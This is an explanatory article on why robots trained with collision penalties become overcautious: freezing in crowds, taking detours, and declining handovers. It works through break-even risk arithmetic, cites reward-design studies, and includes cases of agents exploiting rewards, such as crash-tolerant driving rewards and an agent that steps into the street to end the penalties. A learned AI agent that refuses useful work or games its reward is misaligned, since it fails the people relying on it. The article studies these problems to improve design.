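# Overcautious avoidance of people by robots trained with harm or collision penalties

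## What counts as overcautious avoidance, and how a robot can learn it

Overcautious avoidance means that a robot stops, takes a detour or keeps away from people when a more useful and acceptably safe action is available. It can affect any robot that works among people, including hospital carts, pavement delivery robots and arms that hand tools to a worker. Training a robot not to hit anyone can also leave it unable to do its job whenever someone is near.

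A delivery robot might have to take medicine to a ward at the far end of a hospital corridor. At night the corridor is nearly empty and the robot drives straight through. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) puts the density in such a corridor at up to two people per square metre during a shift change. When the robot reaches the edge of that crowd, it stops and waits until everyone has left. It hits nobody, but the medicine arrives twenty minutes late, even though porters with trolleys as wide as the robot kept moving through the crowd at walking pace.

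Whether a robot's wait is overcautious depends on what else it could have done. Simulation allows that comparison directly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, ran several learned controllers through one scene in which the simulated people walked the same paths each time. A controller called LSTM-RL slowed sharply between the fourth and the eighth second to avoid the crowd, and took a long time to arrive. Another, called SARL, hesitated, then took a shorter route through the centre and still kept clear of everyone. Because the people moved identically in both runs, SARL's route shows that the slower robot had a better option.

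Standing still is the easiest form to count. Researchers usually report a timeout rate, the share of test runs in which the robot neither collides nor reaches its goal in the time allowed. In *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance*, Zhou, Piao and colleagues (2025) attribute timeouts typically to robots that freeze. Long detours are harder to spot because the robot still arrives. In *L2B*, Nishimura and Yonetani (2020) found that a robot that could only dodge took roundabout routes past the busy centre among 15 or 20 simulated pedestrians, and with 20 it timed out in 11.6% of runs. A robot may also retreat from each person who comes closer until it has lost the ground it had gained. Where the task requires contact, it may refuse to approach or touch the person, like an arm that should put a cup into a patient's hand but stops half a metre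 short. In its announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for safe training, OpenAI mentions a simple safeguard for a factory arm that would make any handover impossible, which is to shut the arm down whenever a person gets too close.

Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, filmed similar behaviour by delivery robots on the streets of two English towns. A window cleaner stopped work to make room for one robot, but it seemed to slow down instead of passing, and the cleaner told it to hurry up and gave it a little kick. Stopping can also create a hazard. Another robot braked so abruptly, with no obstruction visible to anyone on the street, that a pedestrian behind almost ran into it. We cannot determine from the videos whether a learned penalty, a sensor fault or a hand-written rule caused this behaviour, because they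 show only what the robots did.

### How much caution is right

Some caution is correct. In another of Chen and colleagues' scenes, two people were about to cross the robot's path. SARL slowed down and waited, while two older controllers rated driving fast towards the goal highest. That would have been dangerous, although someone judging only by speed might have preferred the older controllers.

Whether a robot is "acceptably safe" has to be judged against the trade-off its designer intended. Zhou and colleagues state theirs as weights in an overall score: 0.40 for safety, 0.25 for reaching the goal, 0.15 for the comfort of pedestrians, 0.12 for smooth movement and 0.08 for efficiency. Someone building a robot to carry emergency blood supplies would surely choose different weights. Writing the weights down makes it possible to ask whether a particular robot is more timid than its designer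 wanted, which is a better question than whether it looks timid.

Nishimura and Yonetani compared a robot that could beep at people to make room with one that could only dodge. Among 15 pedestrians, the beeping robot timed out in 0.2% of runs and collided in 11.8%, while the dodging robot timed out in 15.8% and collided in 6.4%. Which is better depends on how many timeouts are as bad as one collision. Some of the dodging robot's timeouts may not count as overcautious, because it may have had no way through without a beeper.

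### Learning from reward and penalty

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The robot acts, a program scores the results, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. At each moment the robot is in a *state*, which in Chen and colleagues' set-up consists of the position, velocity and size of the robot and of every person nearby, together with the robot's goal and preferred speed. The robot then takes an *action*, here one of 80 combinations of speed and direction. Training changes the *policy*, the rule that maps states to actions. After each action the program gives a *reward*, a number that may be negative. An *episode* is one run, which ends when the robot arrives, collides or runs out of time.

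The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Discounting makes a reward count for less the later it comes. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, SARL reached its goal in every run, taking 10.55 seconds on average. Each success earned a reward of 1, but discounting reduced the average reward to 0.338.

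A *value function* estimates this discounted sum from any given state onwards. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward, which measures immediate performance, from value, which measures long-run performance. A gap between two walkers may bring no reward when the robot enters it but still have a high value because the goal lies beyond it. If the value function's estimate for the gap is too low, the robot will stay out of it.

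The robot has to enter some of these gaps to learn what they are worth, which is the purpose of *exploration*. Chen and colleagues had their robot pick a random action half the time at first and reduced this to one time in ten over the first 5,000 of 10,000 training episodes. If a robot settles on waiting before it has tried many gaps, it will gather little evidence about how often passing goes well.

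In this scheme, designers discourage accidents with negative rewards. Chen and colleagues give the robot +1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for hitting someone. The −0.25 is a *collision penalty*, a fixed negative reward for contact. They also add a *proximity cost*, a penalty for being near a person without touching them, which starts when the gap falls below 20 centimetres and grows from zero to 0.1 as the gap closes. Everything else earns zero. Zhou and colleagues used the same numbers seven years later.

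That reward has no direct penalty for standing still. A robot that never moves and is never hit scores zero, so it misses out only on the +1. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, designed a more detailed reward for a commercial service robot. The robot earns 0.5 for each metre of progress towards the goal and a little more for driving forward, and it loses some reward for coming within two metres of a person. It gains 50 for arriving and loses 50 for hitting a person, hitting a wall or running out of time. This reward gives a robot little reason to wait, and theirs timed out in fewer than 0.5% of runs at every crowd size they tested. With ten pedestrians, it also collided with someone in 17.4% of runs. Malmir and colleagues think the same incentives most plausibly explain both figures, and they warn against treating the low timeout rate as a target, because a temporary stop is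 the safer failure among real people.

### Simulated crowds

Most of this training happens in simulation because letting a robot learn by colliding with people, such as hospital staff, would be unsafe. The training also requires more experience than a robot could practically get around real people. Malmir and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated rooms in parallel, giving their robot the equivalent of roughly 150 days of experience in about nine hours. In the usual exercise, circle crossing, simulated people start on a circle a few metres in radius and walk to the opposite side, so they all meet in the middle.

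Two rule-based models control most of these simulated people. In *optimal reciprocal collision avoidance* (ORCA), each agent picks a velocity that will avoid a collision if the other agent does half of the avoiding, so two walkers on a collision course each swerve a little. The *social force model* treats each walker as a particle. The walker's goal attracts it, while other walkers, the walls and the robot repel it with a force that fades quickly over distance.

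Either model can also steer the robot itself, and ORCA then depends heavily on its assumption that people share the effort of avoiding collisions. Chen and colleagues tested an ORCA robot among simulated people. When the people could see the robot, it reached its goal in 99% of runs without a single collision, though more slowly than the learned controllers. When they could not see it, it collided in 57% of runs. Zhang and colleagues add that in very dense crowds there may be no velocity that satisfies all of ORCA's constraints, so the robot halts.

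The choice of pedestrian model also affects the learned policy, because the robot learns what works around those simulated pedestrians. Malmir and colleagues use a version of the social force model in which people steer around the robot but never slow down for it, and respond only when it is within two metres and roughly in front of them. As a check, they made the trained robot stop whenever a collision might be less than two seconds away. With ten pedestrians, the collision rate rose from 17.4% to 30.9%, because people walked into the stationary robot. Training in such a crowd teaches a robot that waiting is dangerous, while a crowd that always makes way would presumably teach it the opposite. Neither lesson necessarily holds among nurses in a crowded corridor.

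### Three causes behind the same stop

An engineer who finds the delivery robot parked at the edge of the corridor cannot tell from its position why it is there. There are at least three possible causes, and a fix for one can make another worse.

The collision penalty may be too high. In that case the robot predicts the crowd's movements well and can tell a risky encounter from a harmless one, but the penalty is so large relative to the reward for a delivery that even a small chance of collision outweighs it. Waiting then has the highest expected reward, and further training will only make the robot better at waiting. Zhang and colleagues state that large collision penalties can encourage freezing, and give this as a reason for their own reward design. They did not test the claim by varying the penalty, but the arithmetic of expected reward makes it hard to doubt. Designers can correct the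 problem by changing the penalty or the reward, or by not fixing the penalty in advance. For the latter, OpenAI recommends constrained reinforcement learning, in which the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate and the training procedure adjusts the penalty until the robot meets it.

The robot may instead wrongly predict how people will move. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, studied the freezing robot problem, in which a planner rates every way forward as unsafe and stops or makes needless manoeuvres, although a path usually exists. Trautman attributes the problem to forecasts that leave out how people make room for one another and for a robot. The fix in this case is to correct the forecast. Cutting the penalty might get the robot moving, but the robot would still predict a collision on every path, so it would also drive on when that prediction was right.

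Published remedies do not always address these two faults separately. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes one group that dealt with freezing by relaxing hard collision penalties during training and adding a reward based on the predicted paths of moving obstacles. If a robot improves after both changes, the improvement alone does not show which fault it had.

The remaining possibility is *over-generalized avoidance*, in which the robot avoids people in general rather than the situations where collisions with them are likely. It then reacts to a visitor asleep in a chair as it would to a nurse running towards it. The evidence here is less direct. Malmir and colleagues point out that SARL gives some weight to every person it detects, including those who are irrelevant to the next move, and that this can cause hesitation. Zhang and colleagues found that behaviour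 near people can break down even when the reward is unchanged. They trained policies among 11 to 16 pedestrians and removed a cap on how many neighbours the policy's input could list. Removing the cap made no difference with 15 pedestrians, but with 17, just outside the training range, it reduced the share of runs in which the robot arrived without a collision from 94.0% to 25.4%. Because that measure doesn't separate collisions from failures to arrive, the result shows poor generalization but not specifically an aversion to people.

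A robot can also freeze for reasons unrelated to people. Six of the eight policies that Malmir and colleagues retrained left the robot standing still in an empty room, although all eight drove it normally when one or more pedestrians were present.

A robot whose aversion has spread to harmless situations needs training with many encounters in which people are close and nothing bad follows. It also needs an input that lets it tell these encounters from dangerous ones. A smaller penalty would not teach it that difference. The robot might still give the sleeping visitor more room than necessary, and it would drive closer to the running nurse.

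## Setting the collision penalty against the value of the task

The size of a collision penalty means little by itself. What matters is how it compares with the reward for finishing the task. Take a robot at the edge of a crowd that can either cross or stay where it is for the rest of the run. Crossing earns R if it succeeds and costs P if it ends in a collision, and staying earns nothing. If the chance of a collision is q, crossing is worth on average

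(1 − q)R − qP

and this is above zero only when

q < R/(R + P).

The fraction on the right is the break-even risk. It is 50% if the penalty equals the reward, 10% if the penalty is nine times the reward and 1% if it is 99 times the reward. A designer who knows the highest tolerable risk, q, can solve for the penalty instead, using P = R(1 − q)/q. To make the robot refuse any crossing with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of collision, the penalty has to be 999 times the reward.

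Published rewards for crowd navigation are far more permissive. *COLSON* (2025), a learning method for steering a robot among pedestrians, keeps Chen and colleagues' reward of +1 and penalty of −0.25, so its break-even risk is 80%. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) sets the penalty at 0.5 for hitting a person and 0.05 for hitting an object. The break-even risks are then 67% and 95%, ignoring its small extra terms for progress and smooth turning.

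Robots trained on such rewards can still be careful, as SARL was. The rule describes a choice between crossing and giving up, but a robot in a simulated crowd usually has other options, such as taking a wider gap or pausing for two seconds. If a safer option barely lowers the task reward, even a small penalty makes it the better choice. The size of the penalty matters most when the safer option lowers that reward a lot, as it does for a delivery robot that would have to wait twenty minutes.

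### What waiting is worth

Waiting rarely has a value of exactly zero. If it is worth W, crossing is the better choice when

q < (R − W)/(R + P).

A penalty for running out of time makes W, the value of waiting, negative and so raises the break-even risk. In the reward that Malmir and colleagues designed, a timeout carries the same penalty, P, as a collision. If waiting would lead to a timeout, W is −P and the break-even risk is 100%, so crossing is better than waiting whenever it has some chance of success.

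More often W is positive, because the crowd will thin out. If the way is sure to be clear after t seconds, a robot that waits earns the same reward later, discounted to γᵗR, where γ is the discount factor per second. The break-even risk falls to (1 − γᵗ)R/(R + P). With the +1 reward and −0.25 penalty and a wait of 20 seconds, the break-even risk is about 15% if rewards lose 1% of their value per second, and about 70% if they lose 10%. A designer can therefore make a robot accept more risk to avoid waiting by discounting more heavily, without changing the penalty. The 10% rate is close to the one that Chen and colleagues used.

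Discounting has the opposite effect when the goal lies far beyond the crowd. A collision would happen within seconds and incur nearly the full penalty, but the reward comes only at the end of the trip. If the hospital ward is a minute's drive past the crowd and rewards lose 10% of their value per second, the +1 reward is worth only 0.0018 when the robot decides whether to cross. The break-even risk is then 0.7%, and the robot will stay put if the risk of a collision is any higher. At 1% per second, the break-even risk for the same trip is 69%.

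Designers can shorten this delay by rewarding the robot for progress along its route. In *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation*, Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky (2025) trained one version of a simulated street robot with a reward of 0.3 for each checkpoint on its route and another without that reward. The first reached its goal in 83.6% of runs and the second in 61.5%, while their collision rates barely differed (12.3% and 13.0%). The robot therefore neither arrived nor hit anything in 4.1% of runs with checkpoint rewards and 25.5% without. In some of those runs, it may have got stuck behind static obstacles rather than people. The collision penalties were the same in both versions, so a high timeout rate does not prove that the penalty is too high.

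Standing still for the rest of the run is the best policy when every available action stays above the break-even risk until the run ends. This can happen because the crowd is dense or because the robot is unskilled. Suppose the reward for success is 1 and the penalty for a collision is 9. A half-trained robot that collides in 30% of its attempts averages −2.0 per attempt. With more practice it might collide in only 2% of attempts and average 0.8, but if it has already learned to stand still, it may never get that practice. *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) likewise warns that an excessive penalty can make a robot too conservative to explore. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) suggests either starting training from a policy that already drives well or starting with a small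 collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

### When a collision is worth its price

If the penalty is too small, the robot accepts collisions because avoiding them would reduce its reward by more than the penalty does. Knox and colleagues calculated the total reward that nine published reward functions for self-driving cars would give for a trip that ends in a crash halfway and for leaving the car parked. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash a higher total. A likely reason is that many such functions reward progress, so by the halfway point the car has gained more reward than the crash will subtract.

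They also worked out how often a car could crash before each reward would favour leaving it parked. They call this the indifference point, and it is the break-even rule expressed in kilometres per collision. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game and deserves some leniency. A car that crashes often after training on such a reward may have learned what the reward favours, in which case further training will not help.

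Raising the collision penalty does not always give the robot a safety margin. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated arm to reach past two pillars whose size and exact position it could not sense. Without a penalty for closeness, the arm learned to pass within 9.6 millimetres of a pillar. With the thickest pillars Hao tested, it reached its target without a collision in fewer than 10% of runs. A collision penalty 25 to 50 times higher produced a margin in only one or two of ten training runs. The penalty is zero whether the arm clears the pillar by a centimetre or by a metre, so it does not reward the arm for staying farther away than it must to avoid contact.

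### Pepper's handshakes

In *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2017) varied a penalty in a task where the robot had to approach people. They put Pepper, a humanoid robot, in places such as a cafeteria and a department reception for about four hours a day over 14 days. At each step it could wait, look towards someone, wave or hold out its hand. A touch sensor detected whether anyone took the hand. The reward was +1 for a completed handshake, −0.1 for a failed one and 0 for the other actions. After each session, the robot's network trained on the recorded encounters.

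Qureshi and colleagues trained five networks, with penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 for a failed handshake. Since waiting earns no reward, the break-even rule applies directly, provided that an attempt does not change the robot's later chances. The robot should hold out its hand when the chance of success exceeds P/(1 + P), which is 0%, 9%, 17%, 33% and 50% for the five penalties. The robot's behaviour fits the rule at both ends of this range. With no penalty it always tried to shake hands, and with a penalty of 1 it was reluctant. They describe this as a change from "amiable to rude", with the reluctant robot as the rude one.

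The network trained with a penalty of 0.1 did best on a separate test set, where three volunteers judged whether each decision suited the situation. That penalty was enough for the robot to learn to tell many situations apart. For example, it waited when someone was working at a laptop or had their hands full, and offered its hand to someone standing right in front of it. Qureshi and colleagues compared the five networks only by true positive rate, the share of positive cases that a network identified correctly, so their comparison does not show how often each network made the robot offer its hand to someone who did not want it.

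The penalty here was for a failed greeting, not for harm. In one example, the person was busy photographing the robot and left its hand hanging in the air. The success of a 0.1 penalty is therefore no guide to how large a collision penalty should be. The experiment does show that changing one number can turn a robot that approaches everyone into one that hesitates to approach at all.

### Other sweeps of penalty size

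A small penalty can reduce collisions substantially with little loss of task success if the robot has other routes. In *The One RING*, Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to find objects in simulated houses while controlling robots of many shapes and sizes. The policy earned a reward of 10 for finding the object, and each step subtracted 0.01. They then trained a version that also lost 0.1 for a collision, and tested both on 2,000 random robot bodies in 2,000 scenes. The collision rate fell from 7.77% to 4.03%, and the share of runs without any collision rose from 46.90% to 60.57%. The success rate fell only from 67.62% to 66.33%.

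This result is unsurprising given the size of the penalty. A collision penalty of 0.1 equals the total penalty for ten steps, and each step covers at most 20 centimetres, so a detour of up to about two metres is worth taking to avoid an otherwise certain collision. The same penalty is only a hundredth of the reward for success, so the robot has little reason to abandon the search. Eftekhar and colleagues describe the new policy as more conservative for robots of every size. The extra caution was probably worthwhile here because its drawbacks were so small. However, the obstacles were furniture and walls, and a person may step into the robot's detour.

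*ContactRL* (2025) varied the reward weights for a robot arm whose task involves touching a person. When the arm was rewarded only for reaching the target, it pressed with more than 50 newtons of force in 52% of runs. Adding a term for safe force cut this to 13% without slowing the arm, but a safety weight of 2 made the arm too cautious. The best version combined the force term with terms for jerky motion and closeness to the target. It exceeded 50 newtons in 0.2% of runs and was the fastest of the safe versions. The additional safety therefore came from specifying a good approach in more detail rather than from a larger penalty.

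In other tasks there may be no good setting. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports a sweep in SafeLife, a grid-world game in which a program edits patterns of living cells and loses reward for disturbing patterns it should leave alone. When the task was to create patterns, every trained program scored below one that did nothing. The final score weighed side effects heavily, and the damage these programs did outweighed their work, so by that score doing nothing was not overcautious.

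When the task was to remove patterns, the programs did well until the penalty coefficient reached about 0.35. Above that, they quickly gave up the task. Side effects fell close to zero only after performance had dropped, so no setting gave both safety and good performance. The break-even rule suggests why a change can be so sudden. If most opportunities carry a similar risk, a slightly higher penalty makes nearly all of them unattractive at once. A robot that meets a wide range of risks should become cautious more gradually, giving up the most dangerous crossings first.

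None of these experiments varied the penalty for hitting a pedestrian, so designers have to find the penalty at which their own robot starts to freeze in a crowd by testing a range of values. The break-even rule can help them choose that range.

### A robot paid to stay close

Some current systems use large penalties. In *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vu and Liu (2026) built a robot that accompanies a walking person, moving in front, beside or behind as space allows. The robot receives a reward of 50 for being within 0.75 metres of that person and a penalty of 200 for coming too near an obstacle. Vu and Liu call the latter a collision penalty, but it applies before any contact, so it is closer to a proximity penalty.

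Vu and Liu argue that the policy puts safety strictly first because the penalty is larger than the reward. This is true within a single step, where a robot that stays close to the person while too near an obstacle earns 50 and loses 200. It is less clear over several steps, because the robot earns the 50 again at every step it stays close. Four such steps offset one penalty, and the policy makes 30 decisions a second, so judged by these two terms alone, spending one step too near an obstacle is worthwhile if it keeps the robot close to the person for about 0.13 seconds longer. The largest values in a reward table can therefore be misleading unless the reader also knows how often the robot receives them.

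The robot still failed in 14% of 50 simulated trials. In some of these failures it became trapped among obstacles, and Vu and Liu explain that it may then stop or take a long detour and lose the person. The penalty of 200 is not necessarily to blame, because a separate controller with its own safety costs carries out the policy's choices. They suggest giving the policy the speed and direction of moving obstacles, which would address missing information rather than an excessive penalty.

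### Where the penalty should come from

Most designers seem to choose the collision penalty by trial and error. Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards, and all eight had adjusted them until the car learned to drive satisfactorily. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) reports a similar process, with coefficients chosen for their success in simulation. The penalty is 4 when the robot or its handler hits a wall, 3 for a pedestrian and 2 for any other obstacle. These values may well train a capable guide dog, but a designer ranking collisions by harm would not have chosen them. Knox and colleagues add that a reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and conditions used for tuning.

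Severity of injury is a better starting point. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) mentions several works that set different penalties for static obstacles, pedestrians and distinct categories of people. Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky scale theirs by unpredictability and potential harm. Their robot loses 1 for hitting a static obstacle, 1.5 for an adult, 2 for a cyclist and 2.5 for a child, and gains 3 for success. The ranking is sensible, but the penalties are lenient. Before bonuses for speed and checkpoints, the break-even risk of hitting a child is 55%. Their test score is harsher. It adds 1 for a success and subtracts 4 for hitting a child, which implies a break-even risk of 20%. They therefore trained the robot to accept more risk around children than their test score would justify.

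The penalty should also depend on speed. If it is the same for a gentle bump as for an impact at full speed, the robot benefits from slowing down only when that makes a collision less likely. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, and the penalty could grow in the same way. If the reward for success is 1 and the penalty for a collision at one metre per second is 9, the break-even risk of collision at that speed is 10%. At a quarter of the speed, the penalty would be about 0.56 and the break-even risk 64%. The robot could then move slowly through a crowd that it should not drive through at full speed. Energy is only a rough measure of injury, since a slow, heavy robot can still crush a foot or knock over a frail patient.

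The comparison should also include the harm of leaving a task unfinished. Knox and colleagues point out that a trip to a drug store matters more to someone who urgently needs medicine than to someone who wants a snack. If a robot loses as many points for failing to deliver as it earns for a delivery, and nine times as many for a collision, the break-even collision risk is 20%, compared with 10% when failing to deliver carries no penalty. A hospital might reasonably accept the higher risk for emergency blood but not for clean towels.

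*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) gives its largest penalty for hitting a pedestrian when the robot had a chance to yield. The next largest is for hitting a static obstacle, followed by running out of time and then by a collision in which the robot had no chance to yield. Because a timeout carries a larger penalty than an unavoidable collision, the robot has a reason to keep trying in places where people might walk into it. That seems defensible for a small, light robot, but less so for a heavy one, because the injury is the same whoever was at fault.

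Knox and colleagues propose expressing all of these costs in money, so that a designer can add them without inventing weights. For deaths, they point to the *value of statistical life*, which government agencies use to decide how much to spend on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation put it at $11.6 million in 2020. If a delivery were worth $10, it would take about 1.2 million deliveries to offset one death. Most collisions are far less serious, so the average penalty would be much smaller, but it might still be thousands of times the reward for a delivery. A robot that began training with such a penalty would probably learn to stand still, which is why raising the penalty gradually is attractive.

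### Whether harm should have a price

Many people will object to weighing injuries against deliveries at all. If the penalty for a collision is 99 times the reward for a delivery, then 99 deliveries make up for one injured visitor, who never agreed to that exchange and may gain nothing from the deliveries. On this view, the robot must not injure anyone, because an injury is a wrong that no amount of useful work can offset.

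A robot moving among people always carries some risk, because a sensor can fail or a child can run out from behind a door. If no reward can outweigh a collision, P is in effect infinite and the break-even risk is zero, so the robot may never move while anyone is near. Parking it also has risks, since people can trip over it and the medicine still has to reach the ward. A designer who lets the robot move has accepted some tradeoff between risk and usefulness, and leaving the number unwritten only makes it harder to check. The value of statistical life is a price for small changes in risk spread over many people, and it does not permit anyone to injure a particular person for a fee.

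This reply is a convincing answer to the claim that harm should never be weighed against the value of a task, but it does not settle who should set the penalty. The hospital gains from faster deliveries, while patients and visitors bear most of the risk, so a penalty that the hospital chooses alone may be too low even if its arithmetic is correct. Constrained reinforcement learning does not require anyone to set the penalty in advance, but someone still has to choose the acceptable collision rate, and a rate of exactly zero would again leave the robot unable to move near people.

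## How a penalty for collisions becomes an aversion to people

Even a well-chosen collision penalty can cause over-generalized avoidance, in which a robot keeps away from people it could safely approach. The break-even rule takes the chance of a collision as given, but a robot has to learn that chance from its own collisions, and it may apply what it learns too broadly.

### How the penalty reaches earlier states

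The penalty applies only at the moment of contact, when it is too late to steer away. Training therefore has to lower the value of the states that lead up to a collision. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate of the current state's value towards

r + γV(s′)

where r is the reward the robot has just received and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. Suppose the penalty is 10, the discount factor is 0.9 per step and every approach so far has ended in a collision. The state just before contact then has a value of −10, the state five steps earlier −5.9 and the state ten steps earlier −3.5. The robot now has a reason to turn away while the person is still some distance off.

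The discount factor controls how far this effect reaches. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the chance that an action will eventually lead to a failure such as a fall. Their default discount factor for failures was 0.7 per step, so a failure that is certain to happen in ten steps counts for less than 3% as much as an immediate one. At 0.99 per step, it would count for about 90% as much.

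The estimates also depend on what the robot tends to do next. If an untrained robot approaches someone slowly and then lurches forward, the collision lowers the estimated value of both actions. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that a critic trained on clumsy early behaviour may therefore rate even a cautious action as unsafe. At the start of training, their critic rated most actions as likely to fail and rejected most of the safe ones. They reduced this overestimate of risk by training the critic on recent runs, in which it had already blocked the riskiest actions. They credit this change with a clear gain in task reward on a simulated four-legged robot. The simulation had no people in it, but a clumsy early policy among pedestrians should distort the estimates in the same way.

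Some designers deliberately extend the penalty to the steps before a catastrophe. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) trained a "fear model" to predict whether a catastrophe would follow within a set number of steps. They multiplied its output by a weight, λ, and subtracted the result during training. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, they proved that an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε, where ε is the probability that the best policy is in a state near a catastrophe.

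That guarantee is reassuring when the danger is a cliff, which a robot seldom needs to approach. But an arm that hands tools to people must spend much of its time within a few steps of a possible collision. If λ is 0.5 and ε is 0.8, the guarantee allows a loss of 0.4 per step, which could be most of the reward available to the arm.

### One value for every person

A value network computes the value of a situation from features that many situations share, so a robot that has hit one nurse can learn from that collision to avoid hitting others. The same sharing can also lower the network's value estimates for harmless encounters.

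Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 10 for a collision, and every attempt ends in one or the other. Crossing a pedestrian's path ends in a collision half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5. Handing an object to a waiting person ends in a collision 2% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.78. The robot should therefore hand over objects but stay out of pedestrians' paths.

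If the robot's only input is whether a person is near, it must give both situations the same value. With equal numbers of each in the training data, that value is the average, −1.86. Staying away earns nothing, so the robot avoids both. If a share s of the encounters are handovers, approaching people looks worthwhile only when

0.78s − 4.5(1 − s) > 0,

which requires s to be above about 85%, or nearly six handovers for every crossing.

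Above that share, the robot approaches everyone. It starts to hand over objects, but it also crosses walkers' paths and collides half the times it does so. Lowering the penalty has the same drawback. With equal data, a penalty below about 2.8 makes the average positive, and the robot again approaches both the waiting person and the walker.

A robot avoids this problem if it has a second input showing whether the person is walking across its path. Given enough examples of each situation, it learns a value of −4.5 when the person is walking across and 0.78 when the person is waiting, however common each situation is. Handovers still look worthwhile if the input is sometimes wrong, as long as fewer than about 15% of the people it labels as waiting are walking across.

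Most crowd-navigation policies already receive each person's velocity, which is the information they need to make this distinction. Whether they learn to use it depends on their training. Zhang and colleagues, for example, always trained their policies with at least 11 people present. Such training would not teach a policy that a lone person standing still is easy to approach.

The choice of training samples can also make a person's presence look dangerous. Lipton and colleagues trained their fear model on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, although catastrophes were rare. Suppose that 1% of a robot's states are dangerous and a person is near in all of them, while a person is near in 10% of the safe states. The true chance of danger when a person is near is then about 9%. A model trained on a balanced sample, with presence as its only input, would estimate the chance at 91%.

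In some algorithms, a single bad outcome is enough to produce avoidance. *A-learning*, described in *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (2016), flags any pairing of a feature and an action that leads to an unpleasant signal. It then flags actions that lead to states where every available action already has a flag. If "person nearby" were one of the features, one collision while driving forward near a person would flag driving forward near anyone.

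*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, by Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), tested how broadly an artificial fear should apply. Their simulated agent had to find a goal along a pavement, and stepping into the street ended the run without a penalty. They built one fear model from single images taken facing the danger and another from short sequences in which the agent approached it. They warn that fear based on single images can make an agent avoid something altogether, like a self-driving car that keeps away from all other vehicles.

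In their experiment, the agent that feared single images received a small penalty almost everywhere, so its best option was to end the run by stepping into the street. Its runs averaged 61 steps, compared with 115 without fear. With the sequence-based model, a low threshold penalized anything that loosely resembled the dangerous examples, and runs lasted 129 steps, compared with 108 at a high threshold. Sanchez and colleagues liken the low threshold to generalized anxiety, in which patients come to fear irrelevant features of a bad experience. But the longest runs, at 135 steps, came from a middle threshold. Every version earned almost no reward for reaching the goal, so the experiment can't show how much useful work a broad fear prevents.

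Feedback on whole runs may also make it harder for a robot to learn what to avoid, because it does not identify which action was unsafe. In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained agents, built on a model that takes in both images and text, to do simulated household tasks. They report that agents trained to prefer whole safe runs to whole unsafe ones often learned to be safe by avoiding progress on the task. Their figures support this only in part. When they added distracting objects, agents completed 61.3% of tasks with this training and 89.9% without it. On the main benchmark, agents completed 65.6% either way, and none of the trained agent's completions were safe.

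### Keeping away prevents correction

Wrong estimates can do lasting harm because later experience often fails to correct them. Denrell and March (2001) explain why in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. A learner that overrates an option keeps choosing it and so discovers the mistake. But if it underrates the option, it stops choosing it and gets no more experience that could correct the estimate. They call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on one again, even a cold one.

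Suppose the robot in the handover example tries five handovers and judges them by their average result. There is a 9.6% chance of at least one collision. With one collision and four successes, the average is −1.2, so the robot stops attempting handovers. It therefore never gets the seven straight successes that would bring the average above zero.

The other 90% of robots would have no collisions in their first five attempts and would carry on, so rare accidents deter only a minority of well-trained robots. The danger is much greater early in training. A robot that fails 30% of its handovers has an 83% chance of a collision in its first five, and it may then stop attempting a task that it could have learned to do almost perfectly.

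The bias can appear even if the robot doesn't avoid people completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example with an option whose average payoff is zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Each learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The learners' final estimates average −0.141, and 59% of them are below zero. This happens because ten more trials mostly correct an estimate that started too high, while one more trial does much less to correct an estimate that started too low. The bias grows in proportion to the spread of the payoffs, so a large collision penalty should strengthen it. It shrinks as the number of trials increases.

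Denrell also mentions research that uses the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who distrusts strangers gives them few chances to show they can be trusted. This is only an analogy for robots, because trainers can make a robot try again as often as they like.

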